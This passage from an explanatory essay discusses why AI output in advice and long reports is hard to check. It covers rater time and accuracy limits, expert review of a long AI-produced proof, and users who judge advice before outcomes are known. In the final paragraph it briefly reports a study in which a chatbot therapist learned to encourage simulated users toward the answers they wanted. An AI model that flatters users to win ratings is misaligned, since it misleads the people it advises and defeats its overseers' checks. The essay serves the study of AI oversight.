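In advice, open-ended analysis and long reports, automatic checks cover only part of what can go wrong. A program can confirm a figure and a factuality reward can check a date, but neither can determine whether the analysis left out the strongest objection or whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. An AI judge can assess these points, but someone has to check whether its assessments are accurate.

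Length alone makes reports hard to rate. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, checking a report with 100 factual sentences would take four hours, and at their initial accuracy a rater would still misjudge about 25 of the sentences. A rater with three minutes could check one sentence. Most of the experiments with gold labels used tweets, single sentences or short answers, so they didn't measure how often raters detect errors in a report of several thousand words. Yang and colleagues' lawyers judged longer documents, but for general quality, not errors.

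Specialists face the same difficulty at the frontier of their own subjects. After its model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In October it announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convincing.

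Another problem with advice is that users rate it before they can know whether a treatment will work or an investment will lose money. The person best placed to judge may also have wanted a particular answer, like the simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot therapist learned to encourage.
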